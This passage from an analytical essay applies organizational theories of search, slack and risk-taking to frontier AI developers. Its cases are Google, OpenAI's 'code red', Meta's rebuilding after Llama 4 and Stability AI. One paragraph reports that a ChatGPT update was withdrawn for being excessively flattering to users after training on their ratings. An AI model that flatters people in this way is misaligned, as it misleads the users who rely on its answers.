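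It is less clear that Google had a shortfall in the usual sense. ChatGPT had been out for only three weeks when the first report of the emergency appeared, too soon for it to have done much harm to Google's search business. Google's managers were reacting to a loss they expected, whereas Cyert and March thought that managers avoid forecasts and respond to results. The belief-based account fits fairly well. ChatGPT attracted a million users within five days, which gave Google evidence that people wanted a chatbot even if it made mistakes. The usual account also fits if we say that Google had fallen short in public chatbots, but this means choosing the goal after seeing how Google responded.

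### OpenAI after Gemini 3

Three years later the positions had reversed, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of OpenAI's best model. On December 1, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the company was in a "code red" over ChatGPT. The Information and The Wall Street Journal obtained and reported on the memo.

Altman wanted the company to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and better at adapting to individual users. To free people for this work, OpenAI would delay advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. He encouraged temporary transfers between teams and set up a daily call for those responsible for improving the chatbot.

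OpenAI's response looks much more like local search than a gamble. It was worried about its main product and used its own staff to improve it. The projects it delayed were newer and less certain, so the emergency probably reduced its research risk in the short run. Meta's costly rebuilding of its AI work earlier that year was quite different. The emergency also changed OpenAI's priorities more than it widened the search, since a company that moves people from building agents to making its chatbot faster may be exploring fewer new ideas.

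Local changes can still affect safety. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Altman's memo called for "better use of user signals", meaning that OpenAI would learn more from how people responded to ChatGPT. In April 2025 the company had withdrawn an update that made the chatbot excessively flattering, and it attributed the problem partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Using such signals again would be a small technical step, but it could bring back the excessive flattery if the company handled it badly.

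Accounts differ on whether OpenAI also hurried its next model. Tom Warren of The Verge wrote on December 5 that the company had moved GPT-5.2 forward from later in the month because of competition. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. When OpenAI released it on December 11, Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said it had been in development for many months. She said the extra resources had helped, but the emergency wasn't the reason for releasing it that week.

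These accounts are partly compatible. Altman's memo came only ten days before the release and already mentioned a new reasoning model due the following week. The emergency therefore can't have produced GPT-5.2, but pressure from Google could have led OpenAI to move the date before he wrote the memo. OpenAI probably brought the release forward by a couple of weeks at most, though the evidence comes from unnamed sources and conflicts with the company's account of its motives. An earlier date would add to safety risk only if OpenAI cut testing to meet it, and the employees reportedly objected over the model's quality.

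On the day of the release, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared, and that he expected the code red to end in January. A week later, on Alex Kantrowitz's *Big Technology Podcast*, he described code reds as fairly frequent, low-stakes events that usually lasted six to eight weeks. He expected to call one or perhaps two a year for a long time. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would begin testing advertisements in ChatGPT, so at least one of the delayed projects resumed quickly.

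That is roughly how problemistic search should end, with a return to other goals once the problem seems smaller. If Altman calls a "code red" once or twice a year to focus people's attention, it is closer to a standard procedure, and the term is a poor measure of how threatened a company feels.

On the podcast, Altman mentioned an earlier code red, which OpenAI had called in 2025 over the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models never took the lead from OpenAI on Epoch's index, but they were cheap, and in January 2025 they attracted an enormous number of users in a few days. A best-rival standard based on capability alone would not have predicted that code red, so OpenAI's managers must sometimes watch another measure, perhaps price or how many people use a rival's chatbot.

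## Organizational slack and search without a problem

Companies sometimes experiment when they have no shortfall to fix. Cyert and March attributed much of this experimentation to organizational slack, the resources a company has beyond what it needs to operate and retain its members. Slack also affects how a company responds to a shortfall. When Meta's AI models fell behind in 2025, it had plenty of slack and could respond in ways that a poorer developer could not.

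### What counts as slack

Cyert and March thought of a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others, each of whom needs a minimum payment to stay. Slack is the difference between what the company has and the total of those payments. In textbook economics it is zero, at least in equilibrium. In real companies, members usually receive some of it as higher wages or dividends than they would have settled for, and customers may receive some as lower prices.

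Suppose an engineer earns $500,000 and would stay for $400,000. The extra $100,000 is slack. If a rival offers her $500,000, the slack disappears even though her pay hasn't changed, because the company now has to pay that much to keep her.

Something similar happened in June 2025, when Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large, and that the terms were more complicated than a signing bonus. OpenAI lost several researchers and told its staff it was reviewing their pay. Whatever the true amounts, a rich laggard can reduce its rivals' slack by bidding for their employees.

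Researchers later divided slack by how easily managers can get at it. *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning* (Suzuki, 2013) reviews these distinctions. Available slack is money that nobody has assigned to a purpose. Recoverable slack is already built into the company's costs, for example as surplus staff or unused machines, and managers have to make cuts to get it back. Potential slack is what the company could raise from outside, typically by borrowing.

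Suzuki leaves potential slack out of his argument because he considered it unrealistic to fund innovation with debt. The largest AI developers can do this, however. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and a lender can value a data center more easily than a research project.

### Paying for experiments and softening shortfalls

Slack search is experimentation that a firm can do because it has spare resources, without a performance shortfall prompting it. Departments compete for money when it is tight, and they examine each other's proposals closely. But when there is plenty, managers can approve a project because one department badly wants it, even if nobody can show that it will pay off.

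MIT Sloan Management Review's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?* gives two well-known examples. 3M credits the Post-it Note to its 1948 decision to let employees spend 15% of their paid time on side projects, and Google credits Gmail to a similar rule that allowed 20%. These are the companies' own accounts of their successes, and they don't include how many side projects failed.

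Slack search is hard to identify from outside because companies also do research routinely. *Performance Feedback Theory*, a short guide to this literature, calls routine research institutionalized search and treats it as part of a firm's long-term strategy. Most research at an AI developer is presumably institutionalized search. Meta's work on virtual reality and smart glasses is a better candidate for slack search, since the division responsible lost $19.2 billion in 2025 and Meta's advertising business covered the loss.

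Slack can also make a company search less. Suppose managers want a profit of 100, and a bad year would bring only 88. If they cancel 8 of unnecessary spending, the shortfall drops from 12 to 4, and they have less reason to search for a remedy. In good years, extra spending holds down reported profit, so the company's goals rise more slowly. Cyert and March therefore thought that slack stabilizes a company.

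A developer can't hide a weak model in this way, because cutting the travel budget doesn't raise the model's test scores. Slack instead gives the developer time, because it can keep paying its researchers while it is behind and doesn't have to release whatever it has in order to bring in revenue.

### Too little slack and too much

Since slack can both encourage and discourage search, its overall effect on innovation is an empirical question. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, studied 264 functional departments of two multinational corporations. They asked managers how much their department's output would fall if it lost 10% of its staff's time or 10% of its budget. A smaller expected loss indicated more slack. Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of slack, a pattern known as an inverted U.

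Their explanation is that slack increases experimentation but weakens discipline. Nohria and Gulati (1997) later wrote that departments with too little slack avoid any experiment whose success is uncertain. Departments become complacent when they have too much, and controls grow lax.

A made-up example shows how these two tendencies can produce the curve. Say a department runs two experiments for each unit of slack, and the share that are useful starts at 50% and falls by 5 percentage points with each unit. With 2 units, it runs 4 experiments and 40% are useful, which gives 1.6 useful results on average. With 5 units, it runs 10 and 25% are useful, which gives 2.5. With 8 units, it runs 16 but only 10% are useful, which gives 1.6 again.

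The falling side of the curve is less certain than the rising side. Lewis (2013), in *A Review and Analysis of the Effects of Financial Slack*, notes that the evidence for the decline depends on a few outliers, so extra slack may help less and less without doing harm. Other research doesn't resolve this. *Organizational slack*, a study of 529 Taiwanese high-tech companies from 1997 to 2005, found a U-shaped relationship, but it looked at performance instead of innovation.

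It is also unclear whether slack makes companies bolder, which matters for premise 3. Suzuki argues that companies with more slack do less to improve what they already have and more to explore new fields. But he also cites studies in which companies with more slack took less risk, and Lewis cites a test that found no support for the idea that slack leads to riskier, more exploratory projects.

### Spending resources or freeing them

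A company that has fallen short of its aspirations can buy a business that might help, which uses up resources, or sell one that is holding it back, which frees them. Kuusela, Keil and Maula (2017) studied what determines the choice in *Driven by aspirations, but in what direction?*, counting the acquisitions and divestments that 530 American companies in information and communications technology announced each year from 1992 to 2014.

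They measured performance by return on assets and calculated each company's historical and social aspirations separately. They set the social aspiration at the average return on assets of the five companies in the same industry closest in size. They measured slack by the ratio of equity to debt, since a company with little debt can usually borrow more.

The further a company fell below its aspiration level, the fewer acquisitions it made and the more divestments. When the shortfall grew by one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely companies differ), acquisitions fell by about 15% and divestments rose by about 5%. The size of the effect depended on slack:

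| Response to a shortfall one standard deviation larger | Low slack | High slack |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisitions, compared with own past | −22% | −12% |
| Acquisitions, compared with peers | −22% | −10% |
| Divestments, compared with peers | +12% | about +3% |

For divestments after a shortfall against the company's own past, the evidence that slack made a difference was very weak.

One of the companies, the telecommunications firm Qwest, had a large shortfall in 2001 and 2002 and almost no slack, and it sold several parts of its directory business. Kuusela and colleagues attribute such cases to a shortage of money. A large shortfall in profit usually means less cash is coming in, so a company without reserves can't afford a solution that requires spending. The pattern remained after they controlled for bankruptcy risk and risk-taking.

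In the table, even companies with high slack made fewer acquisitions as their shortfall grew, though the drop was smaller than for companies with less slack. Acquisitions aren't necessarily risky, so the study is better evidence of what companies can afford than of how much risk they want to take.

### Measuring slack when a company loses money

Profit and the ratio of equity to debt are both poor guides to slack in a company that depends on investors' money. A startup with $2 billion of equity and $100 million of debt has a ratio of 20, which suggests ample slack. But if it has $1 billion in cash and spends $4 billion a year more than it takes in, it will run out of cash in three months.

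A better measure starts from this yearly loss of cash, known as the burn. Lewis argues that only cash with no foreseeable use counts as financial slack, and proposes comparing it with research spending. For an AI developer, a similar calculation gives the time it can keep going:

years left = (cash − payments already promised) ÷ yearly burn

Promised payments here exclude any already counted in the burn. A developer with $30 billion in cash and a burn of $10 billion a year has enough for three years, or for just over one if it has also promised $18 billion for chips.

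A contract for computing power reduces a developer's financial slack, but it can create slack in computing power. Once the chips are running, researchers can experiment with any capacity that customers and planned training runs don't need. A developer can therefore be short of money while its researchers have plenty of computing power.

Estimates of OpenAI's slack depend heavily on which funds are counted. In March 2026, OpenAI announced $122 billion in commitments from investors. A month earlier, The Information had reported that the company expected to spend about $25 billion more than it took in during 2026 and $57 billion more in 2027, or $82 billion in all. The new money would cover both years and leave $40 billion. But $35 billion of the $122 billion came from Amazon with conditions attached, and without it only $5 billion would be left. These figures exclude the cash OpenAI already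 had, and higher revenue than expected would make the money last longer.

OpenAI's commitments were much larger than either sum. Altman said in November 2025 that they came to about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years, mostly for computing. The company could meet them only with future revenue and further investment, so it depended heavily on potential slack.

Meta, by contrast, reported that its operations brought in $115.8 billion of cash in 2025. It spent $72.2 billion on capital investment and still had $81.6 billion in cash and securities at the end of the year. But in January 2026 it forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, which could exceed all the cash its operations had brought in the year before.

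### Meta after Llama 4

Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025. They were well behind the leader on Epoch's index, and many developers were disappointed. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed the largest model in the series, Behemoth, because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

In June Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg recruited researchers for it from OpenAI, Google and others. The deal is a clear case of spending resources in response to a shortfall, although it would not appear in Kuusela and colleagues' data, which include only majority acquisitions.

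Their explanation also helps explain why Meta could do this. In their study, the shortfall was in profit, so it reduced the money available for a remedy. Meta's shortfall was in AI while its advertising business was doing very well, so it could fall far behind without having less money to spend on catching up.

The capital spending is weaker evidence of problemistic search than the new division and the hiring offers, because most of it would have happened without the shortfall. In January 2025, before Llama 4 came out, Meta already planned to spend $60 billion to $65 billion that year. It raised the range to $64 billion to $72 billion at the end of April, partly because hardware had become more expensive.

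Zuckerberg was willing to lose a great deal of money. He said on a podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a greater risk in being too slow. It's less obvious that Meta was taking more research risk, because at least part of this very large bet was on familiar methods. Researchers who had worked for the leaders knew which methods worked, so hiring them may have made Meta's results more predictable. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes rebuilding its systems "from first principles" but also an approach of "predictable, rigorous scaling".

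The bet was slow to produce results. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that Meta had delayed its next model because it lagged behind rivals in internal tests, and that managers had discussed licensing Google's Gemini in the meantime. The new division's first model, Muse Spark, came out on April 8, a year after Llama 4. It trailed the leader by about half as much as Llama 4 had. Meta published *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* in July.

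Meta came close to the leaders in October with Muse Wonder. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reported that the stronger version scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. In November Meta turned to reducing cost with Muse Ember. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) estimates that it matches Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at about a third of the cost.

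Meta was also recovering slack. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs in its AI organization, and Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Nohria and Gulati would expect roughly this problem in a department with too many resources. In May 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs across the company, a tenth of its workforce, to offset its spending on infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*. It also began to charge for its best models, whereas anyone could download Llama for free. Cyert and March treat a price below what customers would pay as a form of slack, so charging for the models recovered some of it.

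### A rich laggard and a poor one

Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had no advertising business to fund it. In March 2023 it bought the company that made Clipdrop, an image-editing tool. By early 2024 the press was reporting that Stability was struggling to pay for computing power. It sold Clipdrop that February and cut about a tenth of its staff in April, before new investors rescued it in June.

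Kuusela and colleagues' findings would lead us to expect this. A laggard with plenty of slack can hire, buy, build and pay for several approaches at once. A laggard that is running out of money will sell or license what it has and drop its most expensive research. If so, premise 3 fits the rich laggard better, because bold research at the frontier costs more than a poor company can spend. Meta took 18 months to go from Llama 4 to Muse Wonder, and few startups could have waited that long.

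Safety risk could well follow the opposite pattern. A developer with three months of cash has a strong reason to release a model early, since a successful launch might bring in customers or persuade investors to invest more. Meta could afford to postpone a model that wasn't good enough. Slack would also have let it pay for more safety testing during the delay, but the theory doesn't predict that managers will use slack that way.

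A developer that depends on investors can become poorer by falling behind, because investors may lose interest in a company whose models are no longer competitive. Its potential slack then shrinks just when it needs the money. Its managers might cut back, as Stability did, or risk what remains on one last attempt to catch up. Their choice may depend on how close they think the company is to its survival point, the result below which its existence is in danger.

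## Risk-taking below the aspiration level

Under premise 3, a company that searches after a shortfall favors options with more research risk. This can happen simply because safer remedies are too weak, but how much managers have to lose may also matter.

### Reaching the target and staying in business

Suppose an AI developer has time for one project before it releases its next model. A routine project changes the model's capability by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A new approach changes it by 0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so it may bring a large gain or a serious setback. Assume that both sets of results follow a bell curve, and let Z be a random draw from the standard bell curve, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chances of closing a shortfall of s points are then:

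routine project = chance that Z is above s − 1

new approach = chance that Z is above s ÷ 4

With a shortfall of 3, the routine project has a 2.3% chance of closing it and the new approach has a 22.7% chance. The new approach is worse on average but almost ten times as likely to get the developer to its goal. The chances are equal when s − 1 = s ÷ 4, or when s is 4/3. If a developer only wants to reach its goal, it should stick with the routine project when its shortfall is smaller than 4/3 and try the new approach when it is larger.

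A bad enough result might also put the developer out of business. If a fall of 4 points would be fatal, the new approach carries a 15.9% chance of ruin and the routine project almost none. The chances depend on how far away the goal and the survival point are:

| Developer's position | Closes the gap: routine | Closes the gap: new | Ruin: routine | Ruin: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 below its goal, 4 above ruin | 2.3% | 22.7% | almost 0 | 15.9% |
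| 3 below its goal, 12 above ruin | 2.3% | 22.7% | almost 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 below its goal, 2 above ruin | almost 0 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 30.9% |

A manager who thought only about the goal would choose the new approach in all three positions, while one who thought only about ruin would never choose it. James March and Zur Shapira thought that real managers behave a little like this. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) concluded that managers are quite insensitive to probability estimates, and that critical performance targets strongly affect their decisions by drawing their attention. Managers also distinguished sharply between taking risks and gambling.

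In 1992, March and Shapira built a model on this idea in which a decision maker focuses on either the aspiration level or the survival point. Someone focused on the aspiration level takes more risk the further they fall below it, while someone focused on the survival point takes less risk as they approach it. This focus can shift, so the same person may take more risk when slightly behind and less when close to the survival point.

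Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, suggested that managers shift their attention between the goal and the survival point, depending on which is closer to the company's actual performance. In the first row of the table, the goal is 3 points away and the survival point is 4, so the managers watch the goal and choose the new approach. In the last row, the survival point is closer, so they choose the routine project. A large stock of resources lowers the survival point, as in the middle row, which is one way slack could lead a company that is behind to take more risks.

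The rule doesn't cover a startup that will run out of money unless its next model is at least 2 points better. The routine project gives it a 15.9% chance of survival and the new approach gives it 30.9%, so even managers who care only about survival should take the new approach. Being close to the survival point is a reason for caution only if the company can stay above it with little or no improvement.

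### Prospect theory and threat rigidity

Management researchers often explain risk-taking below the aspiration level with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 psychological theory of how individuals choose between gambles. People value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. They also feel a loss about twice as strongly as a gain of the same size.

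Suppose the value of a gain is its square root and the value of a loss is minus twice its square root. A manager who is 4 points below his reference point can either recover 2 points for certain or take an even chance of recovering all 4 or nothing. The certain option leaves him 2 points down, which has a value of −2.8. The gamble leaves him either at his reference point or 4 points down, with an average value of −2, so he prefers to gamble. He values the gamble as much as a certain recovery of 3 points. A manager who starts at his reference point and has an even chance of gaining 4 points or nothing values that gamble only as much as a certain gain of 1 point.

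The curvature produces this difference. Loss aversion, the greater weight on losses, has no effect when every outcome is a loss, because it doubles all the values. When a gamble could end in either a gain or a loss, loss aversion can discourage it. For example, a manager who starts at the aspiration level would turn down an even chance of gaining or losing 2 points, because the loss would hurt twice as much as the gain would please.

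In this simple form, prospect theory also differs from March and Shapira's model on large shortfalls. If the manager is 16 points behind and faces the same gamble, he values it the same as a certain recovery of 2.07 points, barely more than its average of 2, because the value curve is almost straight that far from the reference point. He is still willing to gamble, but much less eager than he was at 4 points behind. In March and Shapira's model, a manager who watches the aspiration level would be bolder at 16 points behind than at 4.

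According to *Unfinished business*, between 58% and 92% of the participants in Kahneman and Tversky's original experiments chose as prospect theory predicts. The theory is harder to apply to a company, because several people with different reference points may have to agree before it acts. In *Disentangling risk*, Kacperczyk and colleagues (2015) object that researchers have applied an explanation of individual choice to organizations. They add that many studies have treated risk and change as results of the same conditions, even though a company can change without taking much risk.

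Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton made nearly the opposite prediction in *Threat rigidity effects in organizational behavior* (1981). Threat rigidity is the tendency of threatened organizations to leave more decisions to a few people at the top and fall back on familiar routines. Threats cause stress and anxiety, and anxious people take in less information and consider fewer options.

This caution differs from that of a manager focused on the survival point. In the two-project example, that manager considers the new approach and rejects it because of the 15.9% chance of ruin, whereas a threatened organization may never discuss it. A safety net might therefore persuade the manager, but it wouldn't help people who can't think of alternatives.

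In 1987, the psychologist Lola Lopes argued that most decision makers have a strong need for security, so a shortfall leaves them torn between fixing it and protecting what they still have. As Audia and Greve describe her view, people in this conflict have unstable preferences and choose low-risk options more often than prospect theory predicts.

### What companies did when they fell short

Philip Bromiley's *Testing a causal model of corporate risk taking and performance* (1991), an early field study in this tradition, measured a company's risk by how much financial analysts disagreed about its future earnings. Poor performance led to more risk, and more risk led to worse performance, even after Bromiley controlled for past results and slack. This suggests that companies that fall behind may take risks that put them further behind.

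But analysts may disagree more about a struggling company because they can't tell whether it will recover, even if its managers have changed nothing. Bromiley also assumed that performance had the same effect above and below the aspiration level, so his estimate averages the effect across successful and unsuccessful companies, whereas premise 3 concerns only the unsuccessful ones.

Henrich Greve avoided both problems in *Performance, aspirations, and risky organizational change* (1998) by studying a specific decision, whether an American radio station changes its format, for example from country music to news. This is risky because the current listeners may leave before new ones arrive. He found that stations were more likely to change format as their performance fell, but that the effect was weaker below the aspiration level than above it. Greve's book *Organizational Learning from Performance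 Feedback* (2003) likewise describes high-performing organizations as quick to cut back on change.

If AI developers behave like radio stations, a company that loses the lead should take more risks, mainly because it is no longer comfortable. Falling further behind would increase its risk-taking less. This effect would be milder than the one in premise 3, but the leader would still be the developer least inclined to take risks.

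In *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations*, Greve (2003) separated the decision to fund research from the decision to launch the resulting innovations. He argued that problemistic search and slack search both raise research spending, and that companies launch the innovations if poor performance has made managers more tolerant of risk. He tested this theory on shipbuilders. Gentry and Shen (2012), in *The impacts of performance relative to analyst forecasts and analyst coverage*, count his work among several studies in which companies raised their research intensity when performance was below the aspiration level and lowered it when performance was above.

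Research intensity is usually research spending divided by sales, which makes it a poor measure of risk-taking. A company that spends $100 million on research and has $1 billion in sales has an intensity of 10%. If its sales fall to $800 million and its research spending stays the same, its intensity rises to 12.5%. A researcher could easily mistake this increase for a decision to take more risk in response to poor performance.

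Even a real increase in research spending need not make research riskier if the money goes to familiar methods, and risky work, such as a small team testing a strange idea, might cost very little. Larraza-Kintana and colleagues (2007) add that managers may not see an action as risky even if researchers do. They therefore wanted a measure that includes the decision maker's own view of the risk, since without one it is hard to tell whether a risk was taken deliberately.

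Launches are closer to what premise 3 is about, because a company that launches something new exposes itself to failure. For an AI developer, launches may also be closer to safety risk, as Google's hurried release of Bard suggests.

### Large and small shipyards

Audia and Greve studied factory expansion at 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995, using 178 yearly observations. Demand for ships fluctuates widely and a shipyard has few other uses, so a company that expands at the wrong time can lose a great deal. Audia and Greve expected large companies to expand after a shortfall and small ones to hold back, because small companies are closer to their survival point.

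Audia and Greve's results on machinery fit this well when they compared return on equity with the company's own past. They estimated that a shortfall 5 percentage points larger goes with about 4% less machinery at the end of the year for the smallest company, Naikai (538 employees), and about 14% more for the largest, Mitsubishi (78,104 employees). When they left out company size, these opposite responses nearly canceled out and the shortfall seemed to have no reliable effect.

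The results were less consistent with other measures. When performance was measured by return on assets and expansion was measured more broadly, small companies still held back, but the largest company's response was too uncertain to distinguish from no response. When performance was measured by return on equity, the estimates for a company of average size had opposite signs for machinery and for overall expansion. The evidence that small companies became cautious is therefore stronger than the evidence that large ones became bold.

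Audia and Greve still found the difference between small and large companies after controlling for cash flow, so a shortage of cash probably doesn't fully explain the small companies' caution, though it was an obvious explanation for the companies that Kuusela and colleagues studied. Expansion was also more dangerous financially for small shipbuilders. After expanding, they had significantly more debt and spent a larger share of their cash on interest, while large companies did not.

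Comparison with other shipbuilders had no significant effect on expansion, which is evidence against premise 1. Audia and Greve suggest that managers saw their shipyards as too different from one another to compare. They contrast this with radio, where stations are more alike and Greve found strong effects of social aspirations. AI developers are probably more like radio stations in this respect, since they sell similar products and appear on the same leaderboards.

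It is less clear which AI developers count as small. The number of employees was a reasonable guide to a shipbuilder's resources, but an AI company with a modest staff may have tens of billions of dollars. Age may matter as well. *Variable risk preferences in new firm growth and survival*, which covers 14,760 new firms in professional services, finds that risk preferences change as a firm gets older and larger. Most independent AI developers are young enough that their risk preferences could still be changing.

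### Why the findings conflict

Audia and Greve reviewed earlier work and found only six studies in which performance below the aspiration level affected how much risk companies took. In four of them, including Greve's radio study, companies took more risk as performance fell. In the other two, by Miller and Bromiley (1990) and by Wiseman and Bromiley (1996), poor performers took less risk. Both pairs of researchers had predicted the opposite, so they are unlikely to have sought this result. Wiseman and Bromiley studied companies in decline, which may well have been focused on the survival point.

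The many studies since then suggest that companies act more when they fall below their aspiration level, but the relationship is weak. *Unfinished business* combines more than 3 million yearly observations of companies and finds a correlation of −0.076 between performance below the aspiration level and the company's response, which includes search, strategic change and research spending as well as risk-taking. Performance therefore accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in companies' responses. The average may be weak because strong responses in opposite directions cancel out, as they did among the shipbuilders, or because performance has little effect.

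Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Zhou, Hahn and Lehman (2022), in *Towards a Multi-Dimensional Perspective of Performance Feedback and Risk Taking*, point out that researchers compare aspirations with either current performance or accumulated wealth, and measure risk-taking by either how readily someone takes a risk or how much they stake. A poker player who has had a bad hour but is ahead for the night is doing badly by current performance and well by wealth. Zhou, Hahn and Lehman tested the definitions on data from Texas Hold 'Em games and found that the conclusions about performance and risk depended on which ones they used.

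An AI developer that lost the lead last week may still have enough money to operate for three years, so the theory could predict either that it will take more risks or that it won't.

### Wanting to take a risk and being able to

Ohad Ref and Zur Shapira wrote in *Entering new markets* (2017) that they knew of no research on how companies far above or below their aspiration level decide whether to enter new markets. A study that fits one straight line to all the companies below the aspiration level can't detect a response that grows at first and then shrinks as performance falls further.

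*Motivation and Ability* (Ref, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a company's motivation to take risks from its ability to take them. As performance falls further below the aspiration level, managers generally want to take more risk, but the company becomes less able to take it. The company therefore takes the most risk when it is moderately below its aspiration level.

Suppose that managers want to put 2 units of money into a risky project for each point of shortfall, and that the company can afford 12 units with no shortfall and 1 unit less for each point. At a shortfall of 2 points, they want to spend 4 units and can afford 10, so they spend 4. At 4 points, they want to spend 8 and can afford exactly that. At 8 points, they want to spend 16 but can afford only 4. Spending on the project therefore rises from 4 units to 8 and then falls back to 4, even though the managers want to spend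 more as the shortfall grows.

The archival evidence is on entry into new foreign markets, with 3,926 observations. The supplement to *Motivation and Ability* gives the estimated chance that a company enters a new market, separately for industries with less and more concentration, meaning the extent to which a few companies dominate the market:

| Shortfall (study's scale) | Less concentrated industry | More concentrated industry |
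|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| 0.22 | 9.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.52 | 4.1% | 18.2% |
| 0.82 | 0.1% | 11.9% |

In both kinds of industry, the chance rises and then falls as the shortfall grows. The peak is about twice as high in concentrated industries. It probably also comes at a larger shortfall there, though the evidence for this difference is weaker. Some estimates for large shortfalls are imprecise, including those in the last two rows for less concentrated industries.

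Laggards in frontier AI may not behave like the companies in the right-hand column, even though a few companies dominate the industry. Ref and colleagues explain why the companies in that column differ by pointing to the high profits, settled rules of competition and predictable technology they associate with concentrated industries, which make managers confident that a failed gamble won't sink the company. Frontier AI has none of that predictability, and several of its companies lose money. The number of competitors may therefore be a poor guide to how safe their managers feel.

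In *Motivation and Ability?*, Eggers and Kaul (2018) used patents to study radical inventions by established companies, which are closer to the sort of research risk that matters for AI. They distinguished how radical an invention could have been from whether it succeeded. They argue that companies invest too much in radical invention when they are moderately below their aspiration level and too little when they are far above it. These effects should be stronger in companies that work on many technologies, as Google and Meta do.

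Eggers and Kaul think that a company's motivation to take risks weakens when its performance is far below its aspiration level, whereas Ref and colleagues think that motivation keeps rising on average but companies lose the ability to act on it. Data on patents and market entries can't easily settle this, because a company that does nothing bold may be either unwilling or unable. If Ref and colleagues are right, a company in deep trouble could suddenly start taking big risks when an investor offers it new money.

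Experiments can separate the effect of a shortfall from the effect of resources by giving people enough money to choose any option. In one of the *Motivation and Ability* experiments, 200 people with management experience each divided an imaginary company's resources between options, one of which was risky. Every company had $300,000, but aspiration levels ranged from $315,000 to $800,000. People put a larger share into the risky option when the aspiration level was higher. Since resources were the same for everyone, the larger shortfall must have caused the increase.

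In another experiment, the company was either 10% or 50% below its aspiration level. People put an average of 24% of its resources into the risky option when the shortfall was small and 36% when it was large. Whether the company had $180,000 or $900,000 made no difference on average. The size of the shortfall seemed to matter somewhat more for the rich companies, where the share rose from 22% to 37%, than for the poor ones, where it rose from 26% to 34%, but the evidence for that difference was borderline.

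These averages combine people who behaved very differently. In a third experiment, 289 people with management experience made decisions for five companies with shortfalls ranging from $50,000 to $585,000. Up to a shortfall of $500,000, about 19% took more risk as the shortfall grew and 8% took less. The largest group, 33%, took more risk at first and then less, as March and Shapira would expect when attention moves to the survival point. Another 15% did the reverse, a pattern March and Shapira had not discussed.

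When the company was close to ruin, at $585,000, about 45% of people across the four groups increased the share in the risky option and 41% reduced it. Being close to ruin seems to have pushed people in both directions, so the average hardly moved. A prediction about a single lagging company close to ruin would therefore be little better than chance unless one knew something about the person in charge.

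How much a person worries about security seems to affect how much risk they take. People who scored high on a questionnaire about avoiding bad outcomes put an average of 32% into the risky option, compared with 38% for the rest, and they reacted less to larger shortfalls. What people focus on also seems to matter. *Aspirations or survival* reports four randomized studies of people's focus on the aspiration level or the survival point. In one, people who focused on the aspiration level were more likely to choose a risky option when below it than when above it.

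Participants in such experiments don't lose their jobs or their life's work if an imaginary company fails, so they may be bolder than real managers. They also decide alone. Still, the experiments are the best evidence that a shortfall can make people want more risk, because in the field studies it is hard to separate the effect of the shortfall from the many other things that change when a company does badly.

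### Learning from failure without a taste for risk

Companies with poor results could also look like risk-takers for reasons unrelated to anyone's attitude to risk. Edward Bowman reported in 1980 that, in most industries, companies with lower returns also had more variable returns. Failure may make companies gamble, but the causation can also run the other way, because companies with volatile results are more likely to have very bad ones. Suppose two kinds of company have the same average result, but one has a standard deviation of 1 point and the other a standard deviation of 4. The volatile kind will be at least 3 points below that average 22.7% of the time, and the steady kind 0.1% of the time. If both kinds are equally common, over 99% of the companies with such bad results will be ones that were already volatile.

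Denrell (2008), in *Organizational risk taking*, shows that simple learning can produce a similar pattern. His model assumes only that organizations avoid activities that have gone badly in the past, yet it produces the U-shaped relationship that researchers observe, in which the worst and best performers have the most variable results. The model also makes new predictions, which he found consistent with the data.

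A small example shows how this can happen among poor performers. Suppose each project brings the same result every year, either 0, 5 or 10, and the three kinds are equally common. Companies keep a project that brings 5 or 10 and replace one that brings 0 with another picked at random. The companies that keep their projects get the same results next year. Those that replace them get 0, 5 or 10, with a standard deviation of about 4. An outsider would see that the failing companies had much less predictable results, although their managers only replaced projects that weren't working.

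Denrell's argument is consistent with premise 2, since the companies he describes do react to poor results. It removes much of the need for premise 3, because moving to something less familiar can widen the spread of results whether or not anyone prefers risk. This objection applies most strongly to studies that measure risk by the variability of returns. Greve's study of radio formats records actual decisions, but a station that drops an unpopular format may also just be avoiding what failed.

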